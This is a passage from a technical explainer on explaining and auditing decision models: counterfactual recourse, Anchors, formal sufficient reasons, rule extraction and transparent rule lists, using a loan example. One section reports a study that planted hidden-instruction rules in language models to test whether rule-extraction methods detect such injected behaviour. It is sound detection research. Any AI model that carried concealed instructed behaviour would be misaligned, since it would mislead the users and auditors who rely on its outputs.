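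Random choices in the search also affect the explanations. Hinns and colleagues used DiCE's random search to explain a random forest trained on census data. They tried 50 random seeds for the model and 50 for the search, averaging each run over 500 people, then repeated every run with a ban on changing sensitive features such as sex. A complete search could never find smaller changes with the ban than without it. But in 25 of the 100 pairs of runs, the restricted search changed fewer features on average, so the unrestricted search was missing better answers. Switching to another version of DiCE affected the results even more than changing the seed.

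*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) found nearly the opposite. It trained five neural networks per online course and explained their predictions for 100 students, using five search seeds. Changing the search seed made little difference, but changing the training seed made a large one. The two studies used different models and search methods, which could explain the conflict. DiCE's random search swaps in values from other people's records and stops at the first success, so its results are bound to depend heavily on chance.

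A lender can exploit this variety. In one of Hinns and colleagues' tests, the provider claimed to pick the counterfactual with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that altered sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who checked ten cases would have found nothing wrong, but one who checked 100 would have found problems in eight. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing the procedure, including the random seeds, so that others can reproduce it. Even then, an auditor can't tell which other settings the provider tried and discarded.

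*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) notes that very similar methods can produce very different counterfactuals, and suggests pooling the counterfactuals from several good methods. This takes more computation, and someone still has to decide which ones the applicant sees.

### Explaining a decision and advising a person

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual by changing some features and holding the others constant, which makes sense for explaining a past decision. Recourse, meaning advice on how to get a better decision in future, has to work in a world where other things change as well. "You would have been approved if you were white" is a valuable explanation, but the applicant can't act on it. Recourse also assumes that the refusal was correct, whereas a person who contests a decision says it was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König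 (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* that counterfactuals give her only weak grounds.

Changing one feature may change others. If Ana had to move for a job, for example, the cost might make her miss a payment. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues simulated this in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), using a partly synthetic loan dataset of seven features. In one test, they ruled out any direct change to savings, but savings still changed substantially because other features did.

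Causal recourse takes these knock-on effects into account. It looks for the cheapest action $a$ such that

$$P\bigl(\text{the model approves} \mid x, \text{do}(a)\bigr) \ge t,$$

where $\text{do}(a)$ means that the person carries out the action and a causal model predicts the consequences, and $t$ is the required chance of success. The difficulty is getting the causal model. Wachter and colleagues deliberately did without one, because working out how measurements such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies affect each other is extremely hard. They also point out that treating features as independent is reasonable when a person only wants to check her file for errors.

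### When the lender retrains the model

Advice can take months to follow, and the lender may have updated the model by then. Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how often old counterfactuals would still work. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets, generated counterfactuals with eight methods, and tested them on 1,000 changed models per dataset. The changes included retraining on resampled data, using a different network design and slightly altering the weights. The table shows some of the results for HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit. The last column gives the average change per feature, in units of the median absolute deviation.

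| Method | Still valid | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 52% | 0.435 |
| APΔS | 95% | 0.363 |
| Nearest neighbour | 83% | 0.858 |
| BetaRCE | 98% | 0.920 |
| RobX, balanced | 100% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict | 100% | 1.367 |

Retraining on resampled data changed only about 5% of the models' test predictions across the four datasets. Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals failed far more often because the search stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, where a small shift can reverse the result. A counterfactual can also fail if the applicant falls slightly short of the target. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats robustness to such shortfalls separately.

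The usual remedy is to move the counterfactual further past the decision boundary. RobX makes small random changes to a candidate and checks that the model still approves it. BetaRCE tests candidates on a sample of alternative models, which requires many more queries. Both gave durable advice on HELOC, but the changes they recommended were more than twice as large as those found by Wachter and colleagues' search. The strict version of RobX required 43% larger changes than the balanced version, for almost no benefit.

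APΔS seems to avoid this drawback on HELOC, but not reliably. It is designed for small random changes to a network's weights. On breast cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals stayed valid after such changes, but only 11% did after retraining from a new random starting point. A lender therefore needs to know how it will update its model before it can rely on a robustness score.

### Advice that changes the score but not the outcome

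A bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay, and the model's score is only a prediction of that. Some actions raise the score without making repayment any likelier. Avasarala and colleagues mention opening dummy credit card accounts. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) argues that both ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse can recommend such tricks, because both aim only at the model's approval. It proposes replacing the condition above with

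$$P\bigl(\text{the person qualifies} \mid x, \text{do}(a)\bigr) \ge t.$$

For a loan, qualifying would mean being able to repay.

Tricks can also stop working once many people use them. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens programmers partly by their activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Rejected applicants learn that they need more activity and use a tool to fake it. When the company retrains its model, activity no longer predicts skill, and the model rejects them again.

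König and colleagues simulated this in five artificial settings and one based on college grades. They refitted each model on a mixture of the original data and data from people who had followed the advice. In the college setting, the acceptance rate for those people fell by nearly 80% when the advice came from ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse. With improvement-focused advice, it didn't fall in any setting. The contrast is this large partly because König and colleagues deliberately made it easier to change a symptom of being qualified than a cause.

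Improvement-focused advice is likely to require more effort from people, such as earning a degree instead of automating some GitHub activity. It also requires knowing what causes a good outcome, and König and colleagues acknowledge that full causal knowledge is rarely available. Avasarala and colleagues' alternative, which designs the model and the advice together, also needs a causal model. Their method retrains the model repeatedly until it stops changing in response to the behaviour it encourages.

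Even advice to change a cause can fail. König and colleagues construct a case in which 55% of applicants with both a degree and GitHub activity are qualified, and the company accepts anyone whose chance of being qualified is at least 50%. The people it rejects have neither, and tend to be unable to work independently. Getting a degree makes some of them qualified and gives them all GitHub activity, but only 18% are qualified afterwards. If they supply a fifth of the data for the next model, only about 43% of all applicants with a degree and GitHub activity are qualified, and the new model rejects everyone in that group, including those the company would have accepted before.

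## Explaining an opaque model with if-then rules

The counterfactual for Ana includes a steady income but omits the condition that her record must stay clean. An if-then rule lists its conditions. The rule "If income is steady and the record is clean, then approve" applies to everyone who meets both conditions and nobody else, so a reader knows when it is safe to reuse.

Unlike a rule, a list of weights doesn't state which inputs it applies to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a model that judges whether a review is positive. For a review containing "not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight. A reader might wrongly apply that weight to a review containing "not good". The rule "if 'not' and 'bad' both appear, predict positive" prevents this mistake. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an earlier paper by the same researchers, proposed three tests of an explanation: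 how often people think they can predict the model, how often they are right, and how much effort it takes them.

### How Anchors finds a rule

Anchors explains one prediction with a rule that almost guarantees it. Let $x$ be the case, $f$ the model and $A$ a set of conditions that $x$ meets. The method draws altered copies $z$ of the case from some distribution $D$, and judges the rule by two numbers:

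$$\text{prec}(A) = P\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ meets } A\bigr), \qquad \text{cov}(A) = P\bigl(z \text{ meets } A\bigr).$$

A rule's precision is how often the model makes the same prediction when the rule applies, and its coverage is how often the rule applies. An anchor is a rule whose precision reaches a threshold $\tau$, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. The best anchor has the highest coverage.

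For the loan model, we can let $D$ be the eight types of applicant, all equally likely.

| Applicant | Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (refused) | No conditions | 5/8 | 1 |
| | Clean record | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| | No home | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| | **No steady income** | **1** | **1/2** |
| Ben (approved) | No conditions | 3/8 | 1 |
| | Steady income | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| | Steady income, no home | 1/2 | 1/4 |
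| | **Steady income, clean record** | **1** | **1/4** |

One condition is enough for Ana. Ben needs two, because the model refuses one of the four applicants who have an income.

With a real model there are too many possible copies to count, so Anchors estimates precision by sampling. It starts with an empty rule and tries adding each condition in turn. Suppose that after 50 samples each, two candidate rules look 90% and 88% precise and another looks 40% precise. More samples of the weakest would be wasted, so the method samples the candidate that looks best and the one most likely to be better, until the second can no longer be better by more than a small margin. It keeps the ten best candidates, adds another condition to each, and repeats. It also drops any candidate whose coverage is already below that of the best anchor so far, since adding conditions can only reduce coverage. The search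 always ends, because a rule that lists every feature of the case is a valid anchor, even though it isn't useful.

The rule depends on $D$ as well as on the model. If 96% of a lender's applicants with a steady income also have a clean record or a home, "steady income" alone has a precision of 0.96 and becomes Ben's anchor. The rule then omits his clean record, even though the model would have refused him without that record.

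For tables, Anchors keeps the values named in the rule and takes the rest of the row from one real record. This preserves more of the relationships between features than LIME's sampler does, but it can still combine values that don't belong together. For text, Anchors replaces words with similar ones that are the same part of speech.

On data from a lending website, one anchor for a boosted-tree model was "credit score of 649 or less, so bad loan". A model that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again had an anchor that included "male" and "black", which Ribeiro and colleagues took as a sign that the model would be unfair in bail decisions. For a system that answers questions about pictures, the word "What" alone was an anchor for the answer "dog". The system gave that answer even to a nonsensical question about a toenail in a flowchart.

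Ribeiro and colleagues also applied each explanation to new cases from three datasets, using three types of model. Anchors correctly predicted the model's output in 93% to 100% of the cases they covered. LIME's weights, applied to every new case, were right in 66% to 81%. That comparison is hard on LIME, whose weights are only meant for similar cases. When the researchers restricted LIME to cases where it was confident enough to match the precision of anchors, neither method consistently covered more. A real user could not have made that adjustment, because it required knowing the right answers. The advantage of anchors is therefore mainly that they show the reader where they apply. (In a small test, people also mostly predicted the models more accurately with anchors than with LIME.)

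### Rules with no exceptions

An anchor with 95% precision can be wrong one time in 20. Logic-based methods look for rules that are never wrong. A set of features $S$ is sufficient if fixing those features at the applicant's values guarantees the decision:

$$\text{for every input } x' \text{ with } x'_S = x_S, \quad f(x') = f(x).$$

A sufficient reason, or abductive explanation, is a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) traces the definition to papers by Shih and colleagues in 2018 and Ignatiev and colleagues in 2019. The logical objection to SHAP is also based on this definition.

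A contrastive explanation gives the features that would have to change. With $N$ as the set of all features, a set $C$ can reverse the decision if

$$\text{there is an input } x' \text{ with } x'_{N \setminus C} = x_{N \setminus C} \ \text{ and } \ f(x') \neq f(x).$$

Again, the set must contain no unnecessary features. A contrastive explanation is similar to a counterfactual, but it lists only the features to change, not their new values. With yes/no features, the two are equivalent.

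| Applicant | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | {income} | {income} |
| Ben | {income, record} | {income}, {record} |
| Has all three | {income, record}, {income, home} | {income}, {record, home} |
| Has none | {income}, {record, home} | {income, record}, {income, home} |

You can work out either column from the other. The applicant who has none of the three has two contrastive explanations, {income, record} and {income, home}. If a set of fixed features included neither income nor record, both could change and the decision could flip. A sufficient reason must therefore include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. The sets that do this without any unnecessary features are {income}, which covers both explanations, and {record, home}, which takes one feature from each. These are the applicant's two sufficient reasons. The same procedure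 turns sufficient reasons back into contrastive explanations. Létoffé and colleagues trace this duality to 1980s work on diagnosing faults, and programs use it to list all the explanations of a prediction.

This applicant's sufficient reasons also differ in length. "No clean record and no home" is minimal, since neither half is enough on its own, but "no steady income" is shorter. Most programs for neural networks guarantee only a minimal set, not necessarily the shortest. They start with every feature fixed, free one at a time, and fix it again if the decision could then change. For this applicant, freeing income first leads to {record, home} and freeing the record first leads to {income}, so the same model and refusal can produce two explanations with no features in common.

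### Fast for some models, very slow for others

A program can quickly find a sufficient reason for a decision tree, because it only has to check whether the fixed features rule out every path to a different decision. Sufficient reasons are also easy to find for models that add up a separate score for each feature. The loan model can take this form, with 2 points for an income, 1 for a clean record, 1 for a home, and approval at 3 points. The applicant with none of these has 0 points. Freeing the record and the home could raise the total only to 2, so only the lack of an income has to stay fixed. Because the worst cases for each feature add together, the program is certain to find the shortest reason if it first frees the features that could move the total least towards a different decision.

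Finding short sufficient sets of features is hard for random forests and general neural networks, because the effect of one feature depends on others. For a network, even checking whether a single set is sufficient can take exponential time in the worst case, and finding the shortest set can require exponentially many checks. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, studied networks with a more restricted structure. In a purely additive network, the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of features. Adding terms that combine a few features makes the worst case as bad as for a general network. They found fast methods for networks whose terms overlap little, and for a stricter definition of sufficiency that allows a shared feature to take a different worst-case value in each term. Any set that meets the stricter definition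 is sufficient, but it may include more features than necessary.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) sped up the search for general networks by merging neurons that behave alike. A set of input features that is sufficient for the smaller network, with its error bounds, is also sufficient for the original. If the smaller network can't be used to determine whether a set is sufficient, the program splits some of the merged neurons again. The paper compared the method with Anchors on three image datasets.

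| | Handwritten digits | Everyday objects | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors: share provably sufficient | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| Anchors: time per image | 0.6 s | 1.2 s | 0.1 s |
| Original network: time per image | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Merged neurons: time per image | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |

Anchors did badly here partly because the test required rules with no exceptions, which Anchors doesn't guarantee. Still, anyone who reads an anchor as a guarantee would usually be wrong. Computing a rule that is guaranteed took nearly three hours for one traffic sign, even with the faster method.

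*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once. It calculates an upper limit on how much freeing each pixel could reduce the model's margin, and frees a batch if the limits add up to less than that margin. It considers the pixels together because two features may each be dispensable but not both, like the record and the home of an applicant who has everything. After freeing a batch, it recalculates the limits, which are tighter now that fewer pixels remain in doubt, and repeats. For one traffic-sign network, FAME's explanations averaged 322 features and took 7 seconds each. Those from VERIX+, the leading earlier method, averaged 338 features and took 185 seconds, even though VERIX+ guarantees a minimal set and this version of FAME does not.

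The largest network they explained was a small ResNet, a common type of image network, with a little over 100,000 weights. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. FAME took about 32 minutes per image and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, leaving 548 in the explanation. The underlying checking tools can handle much larger networks. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) tested one on image networks with 14 million to 32 million parameters. But an explanation can take hundreds of checks, and leading language models are many orders of magnitude larger.

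These image guarantees are also narrower than the definition suggests, because the researchers usually let the free pixels change only slightly to keep the problem manageable. For the ResNet, each colour value could move by at most 2 steps out of 255, which nobody would notice. The explanation therefore doesn't show that the other 476 pixels are irrelevant in the ordinary sense, since replacing them with another picture might well change the prediction. An alternative is to check sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, as nuSHAP can. This is fast for any model but misses exceptions outside the sample.

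### Rules for a whole model

Each anchor covers only part of a model's behaviour, so an overview requires several. Ribeiro and colleagues picked sets of anchors that together covered as many cases as possible. On the data about released prisoners, ten anchors chosen this way covered about half the test cases, while a single anchor covered 4.8% on average. Sufficient reasons also have global versions, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) connects the search for them to optimisation problems with formal guarantees.

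Another way to get an overview is to train a simple model to copy the opaque one. An influential early example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996. It builds a decision tree that imitates a trained neural network. (A lender can also learn rules directly from its records and use them in place of the opaque model.)

A copy can agree with nearly all of a model's decisions and still give the wrong reasons. Suppose a lender's log contains 100 decisions by the loan model:

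| Applicants | Steady income | Clean record | Owns a home | Model | "Clean record, so approve" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | yes | yes | either | approve | approve |
| 40 | no | no | either | refuse | refuse |
| 6 | yes | no | no | refuse | refuse |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | approve | **refuse** |
| 2 | no | yes | no | refuse | **approve** |

The rule "approve anyone with a clean record and refuse everyone else" matches 96 of the 100 decisions. "Approve anyone with a steady income" matches only 94, so a program looking for the best one-condition rule would choose the first. That rule leaves out income, although the model approves nobody without a steady one. It would lead the 40 applicants who have neither a clean record nor a steady income to think that clearing their debts would get them a loan. The rule also wrongly predicts approval for Ana and one other applicant.

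A model's owner could exploit this gap. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes "fairwashing", in which a company builds a substitute model that looks fair to an auditor while the real one discriminates.

RuleFit extracts a larger set of rules to get a closer copy. It trains a boosted set of decision trees and turns their paths into rules, such as "income above £30,000 and no missed payments". It then predicts the model's output $y$ with a weighted sum of these rules, choosing the weights $w$ to minimise

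$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_j |w_j|,$$

where $X$ records which rules apply to which cases. The second term pushes the weights of weak rules to zero. RuleFit ranks the surviving rules by $|w_j|\sqrt{s_j(1-s_j)}$, where $s_j$ is the share of cases a rule covers. A rule that covers half the cases therefore ranks about five times as high as a rule with the same weight that covers 1%.

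Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, argues that this ranking could bury a rare but important rule, and drops the square root in a method called RuleSHAP. RuleSHAP also calculates each feature's SHAP scores across the whole dataset. Features with high scores appear more often in the trees, and rules that use them face a smaller penalty:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_j \frac{|w_j|}{\rho_j + \varepsilon}.$$

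Here $\rho_j$ is the average SHAP weight of the features in rule $j$, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

To test the methods, Sovrano planted known rules in five language models through hidden instructions. One instruction made a model write a single sentence about less common topics and several paragraphs about very common ones. The extraction methods received only numbers, such as ratings of how common or positive each topic was and the length of each reply. For each model, they had to recover 14 pairs of a planted rule and an output it affected.

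| | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked rule exactly matched the planted one | 31% | 57% |
| Agreement on which cases the planted rule affected (1 is perfect) | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Total rules extracted from the five models | 8,857 | 7,757 |

The two methods were almost equally good at identifying the affected cases, but RuleSHAP recovered the true rule far more often. This can happen because a wrong rule may pick out nearly the same people as the right one, as in the loan log. The exact-match score is strict, since it counts an equivalent rule as a failure if it is worded differently. Even so, a high rate of agreement with the model is weak evidence that a rule gives the model's real reason. RuleSHAP did worst, at 40%, on planted rules that applied to scattered values, such as topics rated 1, 3 or 5 but not 2 or 4. Ordinary decision-tree copies never recovered a planted rule exactly.

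### Unstable, long and narrow rules

After reading the literature, Sovrano and colleagues rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on several properties, using their own judgement rather than measurements. Anchors got the top score for brevity and the bottom score for stability, while RuleFit got 2 and 3. The low stability score for Anchors makes sense because rules can tie. An applicant with all three advantages has two anchors, "income and record" and "income and home", with the same precision and coverage, and random sampling decides which one she sees. A lender could reduce the problem by fixing the random seed or by showing every rule that ties.

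Rules become long when a case is close to the decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man whom a model put in the higher of two income groups with a probability of only 0.57. His anchor needed nine of a possible 12 conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and country. A reader could learn little from it except that almost any change would alter the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more useful in such cases.

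Coverage can also be very low. In tests on new cases, the average anchor covered 1.1% to 28.6% of them, depending on the model and dataset. Since anchors allow exceptions, two anchors with opposite predictions can apply to the same person. Ribeiro and colleagues expect this to be rare and recommend warning the user and perhaps raising the precision threshold.

Anchors has to cut numerical features into ranges before using them in rules, which loses detail and creates arbitrary thresholds, according to the Alan Turing Institute. The credit score of 649 in the lending rule may be the edge of one of these ranges, not a point at which the model changes its decision. An applicant who raised her score to 650 could then still be rejected. The institute also warns that a strict precision requirement may leave no suitable rule, and that checking precision takes a lot of sampling when there are many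 features.

If-then rules work least well for images. Anchors divides a picture into patches, keeps some of them and replaces the rest with another picture. In one test, it found a few patches of a dog that were enough for a network to classify the picture as a beagle, even when the rest showed water, sky or a human body. The network evidently didn't need the legs to identify a beagle. But the rule refers to patches of one photograph, so it can't be applied to a photograph of another beagle.

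## Using a transparent rule model instead of an opaque one

An anchor or a decision tree that imitates an opaque model describes that model, which still makes the decisions. A lender could instead learn a few rules from its own records and use them to make decisions, so there would be no opaque model to explain. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for this approach wherever a wrong decision can seriously harm someone, as in bail, medicine or credit.

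Rudin points out that an explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere would be the same model in readable form, so nobody would need the opaque one. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time misinforms one person in ten, and nobody can tell which one. As the copied loan rules showed, even an explanation that agrees closely with the model can give the wrong reason. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. An explanation that uses race, which correlates with both, could match most of the model's predictions.

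Rudin also objects to opaque models on practical grounds. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, requires more than 130 answers. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain a mistake. The score also ignores how serious the current offence is. A judge who doesn't know this can't allow for it, but she would see the omission at once in a short list of rules.

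### The loan model in four lines

A rule list applies the first line whose condition the applicant meets. The loan model fits in four lines:

1. If the applicant has no steady income, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the record is clean, approve.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant owns a home, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

Ana stops at line 1 and Ben at line 2. Ana can see that an income would get her the loan, and that she would then need a home if her record got worse. An applicant with none of the three advantages can see both routes to approval and pick the easier one. Rudin doubts that a lender could choose the right counterfactual for this applicant, because the lender doesn't know how hard each change would be for them.

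The order of the lines matters. Read alone, line 3 seems to mean that every homeowner gets a loan, but only people with an income and a bad record reach it. A path through the list can also include facts that made no difference to the outcome. Someone with an income but no clean record or home is refused at line 4, and would have been refused without the income too.

### Growing trees and learning rules one at a time

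Rule induction means learning if-then rules from examples. A real lender's examples would be past borrowers and whether they repaid. Here, the eight rows of the loan table can serve as examples.

A program that builds a decision tree looks for the question that best separates the outcomes. Asking about income puts four refusals in one group, and three approvals and one refusal in the other. Asking about the record or the home would leave both groups mixed, so the tree starts with income. The program then repeats the search within each mixed group.

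Other programs learn one rule at a time. They find a rule that covers many examples with few mistakes, set those examples aside, and repeat the search on the rest. The rule "No steady income, so refuse" covers four rows without a mistake. "Clean record, so approve" covers two of the remaining four, and lines 3 and 4 come from the last two rows.

Both approaches are greedy, meaning they take the best next step without planning ahead. Suppose a lender wants to flag applications in which exactly one of two credit agencies reports a default. Either agency's report alone may not predict the flag, so choosing one first wouldn't improve a greedy program's predictions. Rudin says greedy methods might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate.

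### CORELS

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced a program called CORELS that finds the best possible rule list and proves that it is the best. For a list $d$, it minimises

$$R(d) = \ell(d) + \lambda K,$$

where $\ell(d)$ is the share of training examples the list gets wrong and $K$ is the number of rules, not counting the final "otherwise". With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule has to correct more than 1% of the examples to be worth adding.

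If each rule can have only one condition, the four-line loan list has three rules and no mistakes, so it scores $3\lambda$. The shorter list "no steady income, so refuse; otherwise approve" gets one applicant in eight wrong and scores $1/8 + \lambda$. The longer list has the better (lower) score when $\lambda$ is below 1/16.

CORELS avoids checking every list by discarding groups of lists that begin the same way. For example, some lists begin with a rule about the clean record. Two of the four applicants with a clean record should be approved and two refused, so this rule gets two of the eight applicants wrong whichever outcome it predicts. Later rules can't correct those mistakes, so every list that begins this way scores at least $1/4 + \lambda$. Once CORELS has found a list with a lower score, it can ignore them all.

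Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would be charged with a new crime within two years. There were about 122 possible conditions, which can form some 211 million ordered lists of four rules. A typical result had only three rules and a default:

1. If aged 18–20 and male, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if aged 21–22 with two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
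3. Otherwise, if there are more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

In ten rounds of testing on people left out of the training data, such rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0%. The tie with COMPAS is weak evidence about complex models in general because, as Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand and it might be readable if its owner published it. Random forests and boosted trees are a more informative comparison, and they did no better than the rule lists either. None of these methods did very well, since predicting "no new charge" for everybody would have been right about 54% of the time.

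Like COMPAS, the lists wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones, although they did not use race. This may be because the short lists use age and past crimes, and black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had 4.4 past crimes on average, against 2.6 for white defendants. A readable model makes such a disparity easier to trace and argue about but doesn't remove it.

Proving that a list is optimal gets slower as longer lists become worthwhile. On data about police stops in New York, CORELS took an average of 0.6 seconds with $\lambda = 0.04$, 70 seconds with 0.01, and about 27 minutes with 0.0025.

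### Explainable boosting machines

Rules turn income into a yes/no question, which wastes information if the exact amount matters. An additive model keeps the amount and gives each feature its own curve:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

A linear model treats every extra £1,000 of income alike, whereas the curve $f_i$ can rise steeply at first and then level off. Each term $f_{ij}$ covers a selected pair of features, and a developer can display it as a heat map.

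The best-known model of this kind is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), from Microsoft Research. To explain a refusal, the lender reads the applicant's value on each curve and adds the values. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes these local explanations as exact, because the contributions are the numbers the model itself adds. They require no sampling and no choice of reference after training. The points version of the loan model is a simple case of the same form.

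Additive models can miss effects that depend on several features at once. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that they lose accuracy on data dominated by such effects, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

### The argument from many good models

Many people assume that a readable model must be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data whose features already mean something, such as income or age. The theoretical argument starts from the "Rashomon effect", the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model in a family $F$ whose error $L$ is within a small margin of the best model's:

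$$\{f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\}.$$

If this set is large, it probably contains a model simple enough to read. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) makes this argument formally, measuring the set's size by its volume. We can picture models as points, with those that behave alike close together. Suppose simple models are spread evenly enough that every complex model has one within a distance $\delta$. If the good models fill a ball of radius $\delta$, the simple model nearest to its centre must lie inside the ball, so it is also good.

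*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes large Rashomon sets to noise. When outcomes depend partly on luck, complicated models fit accidents in the training data and do worse on new cases. Developers then have to use simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about equally well. The Florida data seem to fit this pattern. Each test used 692 people, so chance alone would shift a model's measured accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points (one standard error), and models that differ by a point are hard to tell apart.

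*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concedes that the effect may be weaker for problems without much noise, such as recognising a clearly written digit. And "simpler" in the theory can mean a polynomial of lower degree, which may still be unreadable. The paper therefore goes too far when it concludes that opaque models have no performance advantage. Whether they do on a given problem has to be tested.

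### Recent tests of accuracy

In a study of heart attacks, a transparent model, the EBM, was almost as accurate as the best model tested. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models to identify which of 442,067 respondents to a US health survey had had a heart attack. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who has had a heart attack than to one who hasn't. The EBM had an AUROC of 0.8430, the same as XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree model. The best model, TabICL, had an AUROC of 0.8440.

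TabICL is a tabular foundation model, a large network trained in advance on many tables. It takes a new table's labelled rows as context and predicts the labels of the other rows without further training. TabICL took 1,154 seconds on a graphics processor to score 88,413 people, while the EBM took 0.1 seconds. The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model. The researchers had removed two features that tend to follow from heart disease, an earlier diagnosis and a chest scan, which lowered every model's score by about 0.05.

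They also used the EBM's readable form to reduce a gap in detection between men and women. In one run, the EBM detected 89% of the men's heart attacks but only 75% of the women's. Editing the terms that involved sex and adjusting each sex's starting value cut the average gap from 13 percentage points to one. Using a separate threshold for each sex worked about as well, even for XGBoost, which is opaque, but with the EBM anyone can inspect what the edit changed.

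Across a wider range of data, transparent models do worse. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark that ranks models by Elo, the chess rating system, with a standard random forest fixed at 1,000. The best version of the EBM scored 1,292, against 1,532 for LightGBM, another boosted-tree model, and 1,569 for the leader. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the benchmark's standings for autumn 2026, with 99 entries and 51 datasets. A 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one (*TabPFN-3*, 2026), and the third column below is calculated from this rule. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was than each model's, averaged over the datasets.

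| Model | Elo | Chance that the tuned EBM beats it | Error reduction by the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, tuned | 949 | 83% | 35% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | – | 21% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,336 | 34% | 18% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees), tuned | 1,389 | 27% | 17% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 2% | 8% |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 1% | 4% |

Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so the EBM looks further behind boosted trees on Elo than on error. It is far behind the foundation models on both measures. For a yes/no task, cutting the error by 21% would raise an AUROC of 0.900 to about 0.921. A lender might give that up for a model it can read, but the difference is hard to call a myth. Foundation models have also overtaken boosted trees, so a comparison that leaves them out no longer shows how much performance is lost by choosing a transparent model.

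Some researchers are trying to make the new models easier to follow. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) builds on a method that predicts from a weighted average of similar past cases. A lender could show Ana which past borrowers counted most in her refusal, though she might still wonder why the model rated them as similar to her.

One objection to such benchmarks is that they hold the data fixed. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models exposed mistakes in the data, and fixing those mistakes led to much larger gains.

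The choice among transparent models matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 transparent methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting quantities, and linear models were near the bottom. For yes/no predictions, EBMs had only a slight lead and the ranking wasn't stable. The study included no opaque models, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by using a transparent one.

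A lender can find out whether a transparent model is as accurate as an opaque one by training both on its own records. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the scoring company FICO asked for an opaque model with explanations, but transparent models performed just as well, according to Rudin. Rudin proposes requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the transparent alternatives are.

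### Images, text and models too long to read

Rules and curves need features that mean something on their own, as in "income below £20,000" but not "pixel 4,012 is darker than 0.3". Nobody has written a rule list that can do what a large language model does, and a decision tree large enough to do so would be no easier to read than the network.

For images, Rudin proposes building interpretable steps into the network. A prototype network compares parts of a new photo with parts of training photos, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. These comparisons are part of the model's calculation, and Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. But a neural network still computes the similarities, so a person can see that two throats matched without knowing whether colour, texture or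 lighting made them match.

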